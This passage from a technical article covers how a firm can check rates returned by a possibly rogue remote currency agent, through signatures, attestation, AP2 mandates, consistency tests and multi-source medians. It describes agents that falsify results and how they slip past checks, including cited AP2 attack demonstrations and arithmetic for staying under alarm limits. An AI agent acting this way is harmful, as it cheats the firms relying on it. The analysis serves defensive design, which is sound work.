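The rogue agent can't change the rate without being detected, because the publisher's signature won't match the altered bytes and the agent can't produce a new one. It can still replay the old record, because the publisher's signature on it is valid. The harness can stop this with a freshness rule, which rejects records older than a limit the firm has to choose.

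The operator can replay only rates that the publisher has signed. If the pound has been rising, the older rates are lower and wouldn't help an operator that profits from quoting too much. But a loose freshness rule still lets the operator choose among rates from the same day. Suppose the publisher signs a new rate every minute, the firm accepts records up to an hour old, and the pound has moved between 1.2990 and 1.3010 dollars in that hour. The operator can always forward the highest rate, which adds 50 dollars to the invoice if the current rate is 1.3000.

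A requester can ask the remote agent to include a random number in its signed reply. The number proves that the agent wrote the reply after receiving the request, but the agent can still put an old record from the publisher in the new reply.

The signature also has to cover every field that matters. If it covered only the number, the rogue agent could attach today's date to last week's rate of 1.3130. If it covered the number and the time but not the currencies, the agent could present another currency's rate as the pound's. If it covered the currencies but not their order, the agent could pass off a rate as its inverse.

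This would require changes to the sample currency agents, because their models turn the data into a sentence, which a publisher's signature on the data can't verify. A2A already lets an agent return structured data, and the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes an example of a caller attaching a schema to its question to specify the fields it wants. The firm could ask for the publisher's record and signature in the same way. The harness should check these with ordinary code and do the multiplication itself, so that neither agent's model can affect the result.

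The larger obstacle is that the publisher, Frankfurter, does not sign its answer, as shown earlier, so even an honest currency agent would have no signed rate to forward. Services such as Chainlink and Pyth do sign prices, mainly for use by programs on blockchains. To use one of these prices, the firm would have to agree with its supplier that it counts as "the day's rate".

A valid signature also can't correct a publisher's mistake. A signature on the false Korean won price at Synthetix would only have confirmed which provider it came from.

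### Proof that a website sent the data

TLSNotary and DECO are methods meant to prove where data came from without requiring the publisher to sign anything. They address the problem that the operator could forge the recording of the Frankfurter connection because it held the complete session keys.

In TLSNotary, the currency agent connects to the website jointly with a second party, the verifier. Each holds only part of the keys, and a joint calculation lets them communicate with the website without revealing their parts to each other. The website handles this as an ordinary connection. The agent commits to a record of the session that it can no longer change, and can then reveal the exchange rate while hiding other parts, such as a password.

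DECO, published in 2020, also splits the keys. The agent must commit to the website's encrypted answer before it receives the verifier's part of the key, so it can't invent an answer afterwards. DECO can also prove a statement about hidden data. For example, an operator could prove that a dealer quoted it a rate below 1.31 without revealing its account number.

The firm could act as the verifier itself, but it would have to take part each time the currency agent looked up a rate. It could instead rely on an outside notary to sign a statement about the session, but it would have to trust the notary not to help the operator.

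A proof covers the website that the agent contacted, which may not be the original source. If the agent contacts Frankfurter, the proof shows that Frankfurter sent 1.3000, but not that a central bank published it. A careless caller might even accept a proof about a website that the rogue operator runs. The caller also has to check the request, because Frankfurter's answer to a request for last week's rate would also pass as genuine.

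These methods take more computing and network traffic than an ordinary lookup. They are hard to justify for a public exchange rate, because the firm could get the number directly from Frankfurter for free. They make more sense for data behind a login, such as a price that a dealer quotes only to the operator.

### Attesting the remote agent's code

The firm could also ask for proof that the currency agent runs code that doesn't falsify results. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't ordinarily read or change. In *hardware attestation*, the processor calculates a *hash* of the code it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes, and signs it with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer.

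The firm's harness compares the signed hash with the hash of a version someone has inspected. It also has to check that the protected program holds the key for the TLS connection to the harness. Otherwise, the operator could present the inspected program's attestation and answer from a different program. If all this works, adding a line that multiplies rates by 1.005 will change the hash, and the harness will reject the agent.

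Attestation could therefore catch a rug pull that leaves the Agent Card unchanged. But it doesn't show whether the code already falsified results when it was inspected. An inspector might overlook a rule that alters only large amounts, or the program might load its instructions from a file the hash doesn't cover. For a currency agent built around a language model, the hash has to cover the code, the prompt and the model, because one sentence in the prompt could make the model quote a slightly wrong rate.

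Correct code can also receive false data. The protected program should make its own TLS connection to the rate service, so that the operator can't alter the answer on the way. But if the rate service itself publishes a wrong rate of 1.3065, the program will still report it.

The operator also physically controls the machine, and protected areas are weaker against someone with physical access. In the TEE.fail attack, published in 2025, researchers attached equipment to a server's memory and extracted keys used for attestation. An operator with such a key could forge proof that it was running the approved code.

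Large cloud companies rent out machines with this feature, but someone has to inspect the code and approve each new version. That is in tension with A2A's principle that agents needn't reveal how they work. An outside auditor could inspect the code in confidence and publish only the hash of each approved version.

### What the protocols and official guidance require

A2A 1.0 is stricter about connections than about what agents send over them. The table gives the rules in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

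| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Encrypting connections in production | Required |
| Remote agent authenticates every request it receives | Required |
| Calling agent checks the server's certificate | Recommended |
| Operator signs the Agent Card | Optional |
| Calling agent verifies a signature that is present | Recommended |
| Remote agent signs its results | No rule in the security section |
| Anyone checks that the results are true | No rule in the security section |

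The remote agent must check the caller's identity, but the caller is only advised to check the remote agent's. A calling agent that skips the certificate check might be exchanging encrypted messages with an impostor. The optional card signature has a similar weakness, since an intruder can remove it and leave nothing to verify. According to Ghumare, the checking function in A2A's Python library raises an error if the signature is missing, so a developer who uses it avoids this problem.

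MCP's rules for tool results mostly concern their form, and a false exchange rate fits an output schema as well as a true one. The 2025 versions advised the agent's side to validate tool results before passing them to the model, but didn't specify how to tell whether a number is true.

Both protocols allow developers to add signed results by agreement. A2A formally supports extensions, and one could define where a publisher's record and signature go. But a currency agent that doesn't support that extension would still comply with A2A.

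Proposals to improve A2A don't necessarily address this gap. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, July 2025) suggests seven changes, including explicit consent before an agent shares personal data, and access codes that expire within five minutes for payments and other sensitive operations. The changes are meant to protect what users send to agents, and none covers the accuracy of what agents send back. But one of them, sending payment data directly between the user and the service provider instead of through an agent, could be adapted. If the firm got its exchange rate directly from the publisher, the currency agent couldn't change it.

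In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, released a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications. It treats rogue agents and insecure communication between agents as separate risks, and its advice on communication includes encryption, signatures and protection against replay. The rogue agent's signed 1.3065 would satisfy all three. A February 2026 concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses how to identify agents and control what they may do. Those controls could help a firm establish which agent had lied, but they don't check whether an exchange rate is correct.

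Perhaps few organisations use even the basic A2A features. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) searched a catalogue of 22,341 entries and found 65 organisations that publish an Agent Card, but only ten of them had a card that a program following the standard could read. Some of the others had put the list of skills in the wrong format or the card in the wrong place. It is unclear how many sign their cards, and private cards could be better or worse. Ghumare reports that the Python and JavaScript libraries both include signing functions, although the JavaScript library reached version 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification.

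### How AP2 binds a payment to a mandate

If the assistant also pays the invoice, the payment may involve another set of signatures. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let agents shop and pay on their users' behalf. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analysed the security of version 0.2, dated April 2026.

AP2's central idea is the *mandate*, a signed record of what the user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the user approved the purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the user approved the payment. With the user present, the invoice would go through these steps:

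1. The assistant and the supplier's program agree on the terms, and the supplier's program signs a checkout record c that includes the price.
2. The assistant prepares the two mandates. Each contains H(c), the hash of the checkout record.
3. A separate program, the *trusted surface*, shows the terms to the user and asks for consent. This program must not use a language model.
4. The user's credential, or a key held by the company that provides the agent, signs both mandates.
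5. A credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for this payment only.
6. The supplier's program checks the Checkout Mandate against the record it signed, and a payment processor settles the bill.

The hash ties all of this to one purchase. If someone changes the price in c from 65,000 to 65,325 after the user has approved it, the hash of the new record, H(c′), does not match the value in the mandates, and the payment fails. The same check stops anyone from using the Payment Mandate for another purchase.

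### A valid mandate for the wrong amount

The false rate makes the amount wrong before any of these signatures exist. Suppose the supplier's program lets the customer's assistant fill in the dollar amount. The assistant gets the false rate, 1.3065, from the currency agent and enters 65,325. The supplier's program signs the record, the trusted surface correctly shows 65,325 USD, and the user approves it. Every hash matches and every signature is valid, although the amount is wrong.

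If the supplier's program calculated the dollar amount itself using an accurate source, it would get 65,000 and the false rate would have no effect. But it might use the same currency agent. Aviv and colleagues describe a similar setup in which the buyer's and seller's agents share one tool server, so whoever controls that server can influence both sides of the transaction.

Version 0.2 also allows payments while the user is away. The user signs an *open mandate* with limits, and the assistant later uses its own key to sign a *closed mandate* for the exact purchase. The payment companies check that the purchase is within the limits. If the firm sets a limit of 66,000 dollars, it would stop Neaves's 5,000,000 but allow a payment of 65,325. To set a limit that stops 65,325 and allows 65,000, the firm would need to know the rate in advance.

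Aviv and colleagues demonstrated a related attack in which a dishonest merchant gets authority to overcharge. A user asks for a camera costing no more than 50 dollars. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need authorisation for up to 80 dollars, and its quote tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars. The buyer's agent copies this range into an open mandate. A second agent should have objected, but an update had weakened its instructions. The user approves, and the merchant charges 80 dollars for the same camera.

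In this demonstration, the user could see the 80-dollar limit on the screen and knew the original limit was 50. The person approving the invoice sees 65,325 dollars and doesn't know it should be 65,000. The deception with the exchange rate therefore relies less on the user missing an error than the one with the camera terms did.

In another of their attacks, a fraudster with a stolen card runs a shopping agent that writes its own low risk score and falsely claims that the cardholder has passed an extra security check. The payment companies accept both without checking their origin and release the money. Aviv and colleagues recommend accepting such data only if an authorised source has signed it, which is the same remedy as having the rate's publisher sign the rate.

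Altogether they list 48 threats and rate eight of them as high-risk. The category closest to the false exchange rate, in which an attacker corrupts the information behind a mandate before anyone signs it, is one of the eight. They scored it by averaging a conventional severity rating of 8.3 and a rating of 6.5 for how much the use of AI agents adds to the risk, then multiplying by 0.97 because the attack had worked only in demonstrations:

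(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2 out of 10

This reflects judgement about severity, not how often such attacks occur. Eight other experts rated a sample of 25 threats, and their ratings fell in the same severity band as the originals 92.5% of the time.

The problem was also hard to detect in advance. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that checks AP2 software for known weaknesses and tested it on their own system. The scanner found this weakness when the buyer and seller shared a tool server and when a marketplace stood between them, but missed it when each side consisted of several cooperating agents.

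They used their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment was available and Google's public code covers only part of the protocol. Real deployments may add safeguards or introduce new mistakes. They also describe Agent Cards as unsigned by specification, which is out of date because A2A 1.0 allows optional signatures.

They conclude that such protocols should tie the information behind a transaction to the signed records, or stop the transaction if that link is missing. For the invoice, the checkout record could include the publisher's signed rate. The supplier's program and the payment companies could then check the publisher's signature and multiply 50,000 by the rate themselves. They would still need a limit on the rate's age, because AP2's replay protection is meant to stop anyone from using the same closed mandate twice, but a new mandate can contain last week's rate.

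Without such a link, the mandate could make it harder for the firm to recover its money. AP2 keeps signed mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes, and these would show that the firm saw and approved a price of 65,325 dollars. They wouldn't show that the price came from a false rate, so the firm would also need a saved copy of the currency agent's reply.

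## Testing the rate itself

None of these signatures verifies the pound's exchange rate, so the firm's harness still has to test the 1.3065 figure. It can compare the reply with the request, with other replies from the same agent, or with rates from elsewhere. The table shows which of the earlier falsifications each test would detect.

| Falsified reply | Matching and recalculating | Consistency tests | Yesterday's rate | A current rate from elsewhere |
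|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GBP = 100 USD | No | Only if the liar is careless | Yes | Yes |
| 1 GBP = 1.3065 USD | No | Only if the liar is careless | Rarely | Yes |
| 1 GBP = 0.7692 USD | No | Only if the liar is careless | Yes | Yes |
| Last week's rate, 1.3130 | Only if the reply has its true date | Only if the liar is careless | Rarely | Yes |
| The correct rate with a false total | Yes | No | No | No |

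A test catches selective lying only if the firm applies it to the reply that contains the lie.

### Matching the reply to the request

The simplest test needs no outside information. The harness keeps a copy of the request and checks that the reply answers it. This is easiest if the reply has named fields, like those in version 2 of Frankfurter's format. With invented values, a record looks like this:

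```json
{"date": "2026-10-06", "base": "GBP", "quote": "USD", "rate": 1.3}
```

All four fields are compulsory, and `rate` must be a number greater than 0. For the invoice, the harness would check these points:

- The base is GBP and the quote is USD. If the agent returns 0.7692 with the currencies the other way round, it has correctly answered a different question.
- The rate is a number and not text. Many Europeans write 1.3065 as "1,3065", which some programs would read as 13,065.
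- The amount, if the reply repeats it, is 50,000.
- The kind of rate is the kind the firm asked for, such as a reference rate. Frankfurter's four fields don't include this, so the firm would have to ask for it separately.
- The date is right.

Checking the date takes the most care, because the latest genuine rate can be several days old. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets its reference rates with other central banks at about 14:10 each working day and publishes them at around 16:00, according to the ECB's *Euro foreign exchange reference rates*. The latest rate is therefore Monday's on a Tuesday morning and Friday's on a Monday morning. Over Easter, Thursday's rate remains the latest until Tuesday afternoon, when it is about five days old.

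A fixed age limit would have to be at least five days to always accept the latest rate, so in an ordinary week it would also accept several outdated ones. A calendar works better because the harness can use the time and the list of bank holidays to calculate which date the latest rate should have, and reject any other date.

Some programs already do something similar. One program documented on pkg.go.dev gets its rates from Frankfurter, which returns the rate for the closest date it has if there is none for the requested date. The program reports a failure if the returned date differs from the requested one.

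These checks catch misunderstandings and honest mistakes, but the rogue agent can fill in whatever the caller expects. It can put today's date next to last week's 1.3130, or call the high-street bank's 1.3300 a mid-market rate. The fields are still useful because they make the agent state a specific claim that the firm can later disprove.

### Redoing the multiplication

The harness itself should also multiply the amount by the rate. Frankfurter leaves this step to its users and provides a few lines of code for it.

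If the harness compares its result with the agent's total, it has to allow for rounding. A rate given to four decimal places can be off by up to 0.00005, so an honest total for the invoice could differ by up to

50,000 × 0.00005 = 2.50 USD

With a reported rate of 1.3000, the false total of 65,325 is off by 325 dollars and clearly fails. But if the agent rounds the rate to one decimal place, as an agent mentioned earlier may have done, the rounding allowance grows to 2,500 dollars and the false total passes. The firm should require at least four decimal places and pay the amount its own code calculates.

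### Rates that have to fit together

A *consistency test* compares several answers from the same source with each other. The harness could ask the currency agent for a few more rates and check two equations:

R(GBP→USD) × R(USD→GBP) = 1

R(GBP→EUR) × R(EUR→USD) = R(GBP→USD)

The second is the triangle test. If rates in a real market failed it, a trader could profit by changing pounds into euros, euros into dollars and dollars back into pounds, or by making the same trades in reverse. This is called *triangular arbitrage*. *Double Exponential Instability of Triangular Arbitrage Systems* (2012) traces the condition that rules it out to an 1838 book by Cournot.

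Suppose a euro costs 1.1700 dollars and a pound costs 1.1111 euros. Going through the euro, a pound costs 1.1111 × 1.1700, or about 1.3000 dollars. If the rogue agent has changed only its pound–dollar rate to 1.3065, that rate is 0.5% higher than the one calculated through the euro. The inverse test fails too, because multiplying 1.3065 by the unchanged dollar–pound rate of 0.7692 gives about 1.0050 instead of 1.

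The harness needs a tolerance for both tests. In *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market*, Fenn, Howison and colleagues (2008) examined second-by-second prices at which HSBC was ready to trade, mostly from October 2005. When they multiplied the rates around a triangle, using the buying or selling price a real trader would face, the product was typically between 0.9999 and 1. It sometimes rose above 1, but by less than 0.01% in 94% of cases and for five seconds or less in 95%.

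Published rates are less consistent with one another than prices for immediate trading. *Simplicial Convolutional Filters* (2022) treats a set of rates as inconsistent if two successive exchanges produce a gain or loss of more than 0.3%, and a table of seven currencies from Yahoo! Finance failed this test. Fenn and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used approximate quotes and found gaps lasting many minutes, in one case over two hours, which they attribute to the quality of the data. A tolerance of 0.01% would therefore reject many genuine tables, and one of 0.5% or more would accept the altered rate.

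When a set of rates fails, a program can calculate the nearest consistent set, as *Simplicial Convolutional Filters* does, but this is a poor way to correct a falsified rate. With three currencies of equal weight, the standard calculation (least squares on the logarithms of the rates) leaves two-thirds of the error in the altered rate and spreads the rest over the other two rates. The repaired pound–dollar rate would be 1.3043, the invoice would come to about 65,216 dollars, and the euro rates would now be wrong as well.

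### A lie that passes every consistency test

A slightly more careful liar has nothing to fear from these tests. Let v_i be the value of currency i in dollars. Here the dollar has the value 1, the euro 1.17 and the pound 1.30. The rate from currency i to currency j is then

R_ij = v_i / v_j

Suppose the rogue agent raises the pound's value by 1%, from 1.30 to 1.313, and calculates all its rates from the new value.

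| Rate or test | True values | Pound raised to 1.313 |
|---|---|---|
| GBP→USD | 1.3000 | 1.3130 |
| GBP→EUR | 1.1111 | 1.1222 |
| EUR→USD | 1.1700 | 1.1700 |
| USD→GBP | 0.7692 | 0.7616 |
| GBP→EUR × EUR→USD | 1.3000 | 1.3130 |
| GBP→USD × USD→GBP | 1 | 1 |

Both tests pass in both columns, apart from rounding, although the false rate adds 650 dollars to the invoice.

The same is true of any longer chain of exchanges that returns to its starting point. For currencies a, b, c and d, the product is

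(v_a / v_b) × (v_b / v_c) × (v_c / v_d) × (v_d / v_a) = 1

Each value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel. This happens for any positive values, true or false, and for a chain of any length. Even an agent that inverted every rate would pass, because it would have replaced each v_i with 1/v_i.

Conversely, any set of rates that passes every inverse and triangle test comes from some list of currency values. Let v_i = R(i→USD) be the value of currency i in dollars. The triangle through the dollar then gives R_ij = R(i→USD) × R(USD→j) = v_i / v_j. So the tests accept exactly the sets of rates that come from a list of values, but they can't show whether the list is the true one.

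Testing more currencies doesn't help. Palasek (2014), in *Arbitrage-free exchange rate ensembles over a general trade network*, proved that a consistent set of rates among n currencies has n − 1 free values. The ECB publishes rates for 30 currencies against the euro, so there are 31 currencies and 465 pairs. A liar can choose 30 of those rates and calculate the other 435. Longer chains don't help either. According to *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), if every pair has a rate and every triangle passes, every longer chain passes too.

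An honest service may calculate its rates this way. According to its documentation, Frankfurter derives some pairs from a provider's own rates for the two currencies. In one of its examples, a euro costs 1.089 dollars or 0.8623 pounds, so a pound costs 1.089 / 0.8623, or 1.2629 dollars. This rate would pass the triangle test even if the euro-to-pound rate were wrong.

Electrical engineers know the same problem from power grids. A grid operator estimates the state of the network, x, from many meter readings, z, which should equal Hx for a known matrix H, apart from small errors. Its software looks for readings that don't fit the estimate x̂. But an attacker who adds Hc to the readings, for any c, moves the estimate by c and leaves the mismatch unchanged:

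(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Taking logarithms puts exchange rates into this form, because log R_ij = log v_i − log v_j. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes that such an attack generally requires controlling several meters at once. The rogue currency agent's task is easier because it supplies all the rates itself.

*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) proposes securing a chosen set of meters so that no undetectable attack is possible. For exchange rates, the equivalent is a set of outside rates that links all the currencies. Suppose the firm has only one outside rate, 1.17 dollars per euro. This links the euro and the dollar but not the pound, so the agent can still multiply the pound's value by any number without contradicting that rate. In general, if the outside rates leave the currencies in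 two unconnected groups, the agent can multiply every value in one group by the same number and still pass all the tests.

Once outside rates link every currency, the firm can calculate all the other rates from them. A second outside rate, such as 1.1111 euros to the pound, would complete the links here and show that 1.3130 is false. To check the invoice alone, the firm needs only one outside rate between the pound and the dollar, which it can compare directly with the agent's rate.

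Consistency tests are still worth running when the extra rates are free. The tests catch an agent that changes one rate without adjusting the others to match, and a model that miscopies a digit.

### Comparing with yesterday's rate

The firm may already have an outside rate in its records, such as yesterday's rate from a central bank. If the currency agent's rate differs from it by more than a set limit, the harness raises an alarm. The limit has to allow for a normal day's movement.

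*EXFormer* (2025), a study of exchange-rate forecasting, reports a standard deviation of 0.561% for daily changes in the pound–dollar rate between May 2010 and August 2024. The standard deviation measures the typical size of a change. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) reports 8.4% a year, calculated from monthly changes between 1996 and 2024. This is equivalent to about 0.53% a day.

A common choice is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations, here 1.68%. If yesterday's rate was 1.3000, the harness would accept any rate from 1.2781 to 1.3219. If daily changes follow a normal distribution, an honest rate falls outside this band 0.27% of the time, or about once in 370 days.

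The rogue agent adds 0.5% to the real change since yesterday. The false rate exceeds the upper limit only if the pound has really risen by more than 1.18%, or about 2.1 standard deviations. This happens about 1.8% of the time, so the test would miss more than 98% of the false rates. A narrower band would catch more false rates but also reject more correct ones.

| Band around yesterday's rate | Alarms for honest rates | Alarms for a rate 0.5% too high |
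|---|---|---|
| ±0.56% (1 standard deviation) | 32% | 49% |
| ±1.12% (2 standard deviations) | 4.6% | 14% |
| ±1.68% (3 standard deviations) | 0.27% | 1.8% |

None of these bands would be much use. With the narrowest band, the firm would investigate nearly a third of genuine rates and still miss half the false ones.

The rogue operator can evade the test even more easily because it knows the true rate before it decides how much to add. On a day when the pound has fallen by 0.5%, the false rate is almost the same as the previous day's true rate. If the pound hasn't moved, an operator that knows the limit could add up to 1.68%, or 1,092 dollars on the invoice.

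### False alarms and sudden moves

The figures in the table assume a bell curve, but exchange rates have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts. Statisticians measure this with *excess kurtosis*,

μ₄ / σ⁴ − 3

where σ is the standard deviation and μ₄ is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of 0. *Complexity of Financial Time Series* (2025) gives 14.26 for the pound–dollar rate, more than for Bitcoin, gold or natural gas.

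*EXFormer* gives 22, mostly because of a single day on which the rate moved by about 9.3%, or 16.5 standard deviations. A bell curve would practically never produce a move that large. A harness that accepted only rates within three standard deviations would have rejected every genuine rate that day, when the accounts department most needed a current one.

Large moves also tend to come close together. The standard deviation was 0.716% in the second-to-last tenth of the period, which was turbulent, and 0.419% in the last tenth, which was calm. A fixed band of ±1.68% would have flagged about 1.9% of true rates in the turbulent tenth, seven times the intended share. In the calm tenth, it would have caught the 0.5% distortion only about 0.24% of the time. If the firm instead set the band at three standard deviations of recent movements, it would still catch only 3.5% of the false rates in the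 calm tenth and 1.1% in the turbulent one.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often the agent falsifies a reply. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains the 0.5% distortion. In a million replies, the band around yesterday's rate would catch about 18 of the 1,000 falsified ones and set off about 2,700 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 155 would be real, so the accounts department would soon learn to ignore them.

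### Comparing with a current rate

A newer outside rate makes the comparison much stronger, because the market has had less time to move. *EXFormer* found little relation between one day's change and the next. When changes are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the time. If movement were spread evenly over 24 hours, the standard deviation over t hours would be

0.561% × √(t / 24)

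This is a rough guide, since the market is busier at some hours than others. The first three rows of the table use it and assume that the outside source has no errors. The last row assumes a source read at the same moment, whose rate differs from the agent's honest rate with a standard deviation of 0.05%. In the earlier example, the second source's rate of 1.3007 differed from 1.3000 by about that much.

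| Age of the outside rate | Standard deviation | Alarm limit (3 standard deviations) | Alarms for a rate 0.5% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.56% | 1.68% | 1.8% |
| 6 hours | 0.28% | 0.84% | 11% |
| 1 hour | 0.11% | 0.34% | 91% |
| None | 0.05% | 0.15% | Practically all |

With a simultaneous source, a false rate of 1.3065 is ten standard deviations from the expected value. The harness would miss it only if the two sources differed by at least seven standard deviations in the opposite direction. Under a bell curve, the chance of this is about one in a trillion. A miss is far more likely to come from a fault in the outside source.

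False alarms would still outnumber real ones. In a million replies, the harness would catch all 1,000 false rates, but the 0.15% limit would also set off about 2,700 false alarms. Raising the limit to 0.25%, halfway between no error and the 0.5% distortion, would leave almost no false alarms or misses if the errors follow the bell curve. But the operator could choose a smaller distortion. With the limit at 0.25%, it could add 0.1% to each rate, set off an alarm only about 0.13% of the time, and take 65 dollars per invoice.

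With the 0.15% limit, an operator that added only 0.05% would set off an alarm about 2.3% of the time. It would steal 32.50 dollars per invoice, or 65,000 dollars over 2,000 invoices, a tenth of the loss in the main example. So the comparison limits how much a careful operator can steal, but doesn't prevent the theft entirely.

The two rates must also be of the same kind. According to the ECB's *Exchange rates*, its reference rates are averages of buying and selling rates and may differ from the rates of actual transactions. If the firm asked what a pound costs at the high-street bank, an honest answer of 1.3300 would differ from the reference rate by 2.3% and set off a false alarm.

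### The median of several sources

A single outside source can also be wrong. If the currency agent reports 1.3065 and the outside source reports 1.3000, the harness can detect the disagreement but cannot determine which rate is wrong. With a third source, the harness can settle this by sorting the three rates and taking the middle one, the *median*.

If at most f sources lie, 2f + 1 sources are enough to keep the median within the range of the honest answers. When the answers are sorted, the median is in position f + 1, so at least f + 1 answers, including the median itself, are as high as the median or higher. If the median were above every honest answer, all of those answers would be lies, but at most f sources lie. The same argument rules out a median below every honest answer.

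With only 2f sources, f dishonest sources could all give the same false rate while the f honest ones gave the true rate, and the harness could not tell which rate was true.

For the invoice, suppose two honest sources report 1.3000 and 1.3007. The table compares the median with the average for two different lies.

| Third source's rate | Median | Invoice at the median | Average | Invoice at the average |
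|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3065 | 1.3007 | 65,035 | 1.3024 | 65,120 |
| 100 | 1.3007 | 65,035 | 34.2002 | About 1,710,000 |

Using the median limits the firm's loss to 35 dollars, however large the lie. A single liar can move the average as far as it wants, as happened at Synthetix with one false price for the won.

But the median is reliable only when the honest answers are close together. Suppose one honest source still shows last week's rate of 1.3130. The three rates are then 1.3000, 1.3065 and 1.3130, and the median is the rogue agent's number. The rule still holds, since 1.3065 lies between the two honest answers, but it no longer protects the firm. The harness therefore has to check the date of each rate before it takes the median.

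### How rate services combine their sources

Services that publish rates face the same problem. According to the Bank of Canada's *Background information on foreign exchange rates*, the bank collects a quote for each currency pair every minute for eight hours, 480 in all. It deletes the 12 highest and the 12 lowest and averages the other 456. A few minutes of wildly wrong quotes would have almost no effect. If the wrong quotes lasted an hour, most of them would remain in the average. A median would still stay within the range of the correct quotes, as long as most quotes were correct.

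Frankfurter now combines rates from 111 central banks and other official sources by default, and excludes outliers. On request, it lists each provider's own rate and date and marks the ones it excluded, which would give the firm much more to check than a single number. FXFeed's *Data Quality Guarantee*, a commercial service's description of its own product, promises that the service uses at least three independent sources for major currencies and excludes rates far from the median. By the rule above, three sources can tolerate one that gives false rates.

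Programs on blockchains get outside data from services called oracles, which also combine sources. Hochschule Mittweida's *Data Aggregation Methods* describes a method that discards the lowest and highest quarters of the values and then takes the mean, the median or the mode (the most frequent value). The mode would be a poor choice for exchange rates. Suppose three honest sources report 1.3000, 1.3002 and 1.3007, and two colluding ones both report 1.3065. The median is 1.3007, but the mode is 1.3065 because only the colluding sources agree to the last digit.

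### Sources that aren't independent

The rule depends on how many sources lie, so it matters what counts as a separate source. Suppose the firm asks three currency agents from three different companies, and all three get their rates from Frankfurter. If one agent lies, the median is still correct because the other two pass on the correct rate. But if Frankfurter is wrong, all three report the same false rate, and their agreement makes it look reliable.

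If three independent sources were each wrong 1% of the time, at least two of them would be wrong together about 0.03% of the time:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If three rate sources all depend on one service that is wrong 1% of the time, all three are wrong together 1% of the time. That is more than 30 times as often as two or more would be wrong if each erred independently 1% of the time.

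Shared sources are easy to overlook. Apify's *Frankfurter FX Rates Scraper*, a tool that AI agents can call for exchange rates, gets them from Frankfurter and lists the ECB as their source. If a firm compared this tool with Frankfurter's older service, which has only ECB rates, and with the ECB's own website, all three rates would have the same original source. One company could also run several currency agents under different names.

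A2A hides how a remote agent works, so the firm can't see which rate service an agent uses, and a rogue agent could lie about this too if asked. Agents that always agree to the last digit probably share a source, because independent sources usually differ slightly. The firm is safer choosing the sources itself and having its own code contact them.

### When the firm doesn't need the remote agent

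If the harness gets a reliable current rate every time it checks the currency agent, it could multiply 50,000 by that rate itself and never send the request. The rogue agent would then have no opportunity to lie, and its operator wouldn't learn that the firm is about to pay 50,000 pounds. The rate is easy to get for a major currency pair, because Frankfurter is free, needs no registration and offers an MCP server that agents can use.

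The firm would still be trusting someone, and official sources make mistakes too. The ECB's *Euro foreign exchange reference rates* (2019) reports that some of the bank's PDF files contained incorrect historical rates from late November 2018 to late January 2019, though the same rates were correct in its other formats. The Bank of Canada warns that its data may be late or missing and advises users not to depend on it alone. For large payments, the harness could take the median of the rates from three independent official sources.

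A firm that uses Frankfurter should also choose between its combined rate and a specific provider's rate. Frankfurter recommends a specific provider where official rates are required, because the last decimal places of the combined rate may change as new data arrive. Someone repeating the lookup for an audit months later might get a slightly different combined rate from the one the firm used.

A remote agent is still useful if it offers something the firm can't look up. The clearest example is a quote from a company that will exchange the money. The ECB strongly discourages using its reference rates for transactions, and nobody has to sell pounds at the published rate of 1.3000. The firm would pay the rate the company quotes, and comparing that with the reference rate shows how much the company charges for its service. If the company quotes 1.3065, the firm can see that it would pay 325 dollars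 more than at the reference rate, and it can ask other dealers for their prices.

### Data with no public reference

Some rates have no official source to check them against. The ECB stopped publishing a rate for the Russian rouble after 1 March 2022 because it could no longer set one that represented the market. Many other facts a firm might request from a remote agent, such as a private supplier's price, were never public.

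An old rate soon becomes little use for checking a new one. Even if the rouble were only as volatile as the pound, with an annual standard deviation of about 8.4%, its standard deviation over the four and a half years since that date would be about 18%. A band of three standard deviations would then allow errors of more than 50% in either direction.

The firm may be able to calculate the missing rate through other currencies. If it has no outside rate from the rouble to the euro but can find trustworthy ones from the rouble to the Chinese yuan and from the yuan to the euro, it can multiply them to get the rate it needs. This is the triangle equation again, but with outside rates, which the rogue agent can't adjust to fit its lie. If no outside rate involves the rouble, Palasek's result means that rates between other currencies can't determine its rate to the euro.

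Several independent dealers can replace a public source, and the median rule applies to them as long as most are honest. If a publisher requires a login to see its data, the firm could instead ask for the publisher's signature or a web-data proof.

When the operator trades the currency itself, the firm can also ask for binding prices to buy and to sell, without saying which it wants to do. Suppose the pound is worth 1.3000 dollars, but the firm doesn't know this. An honest dealer might offer to buy pounds at 1.2998 and sell them at 1.3002. If a dishonest dealer raises both prices by 0.5%, to 1.3063 and 1.3067, a customer selling 50,000 pounds would receive 315 dollars more than they are worth, at the dealer's expense.

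The dealer could protect itself by quoting 1.2935 and 1.3065, which cheats customers in both directions. But the gap between those prices is 1%, compared with 0.03% for the honest dealer, and the firm can compare the gaps without knowing the true rate. The method fails if the dealer can guess which side the firm is on, for example because the question mentions a British supplier or the firm only buys pounds. It also doesn't work on an agent that only reports rates, since that agent loses nothing when its number is wrong.

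## Acting on a failed check and auditing agents over time

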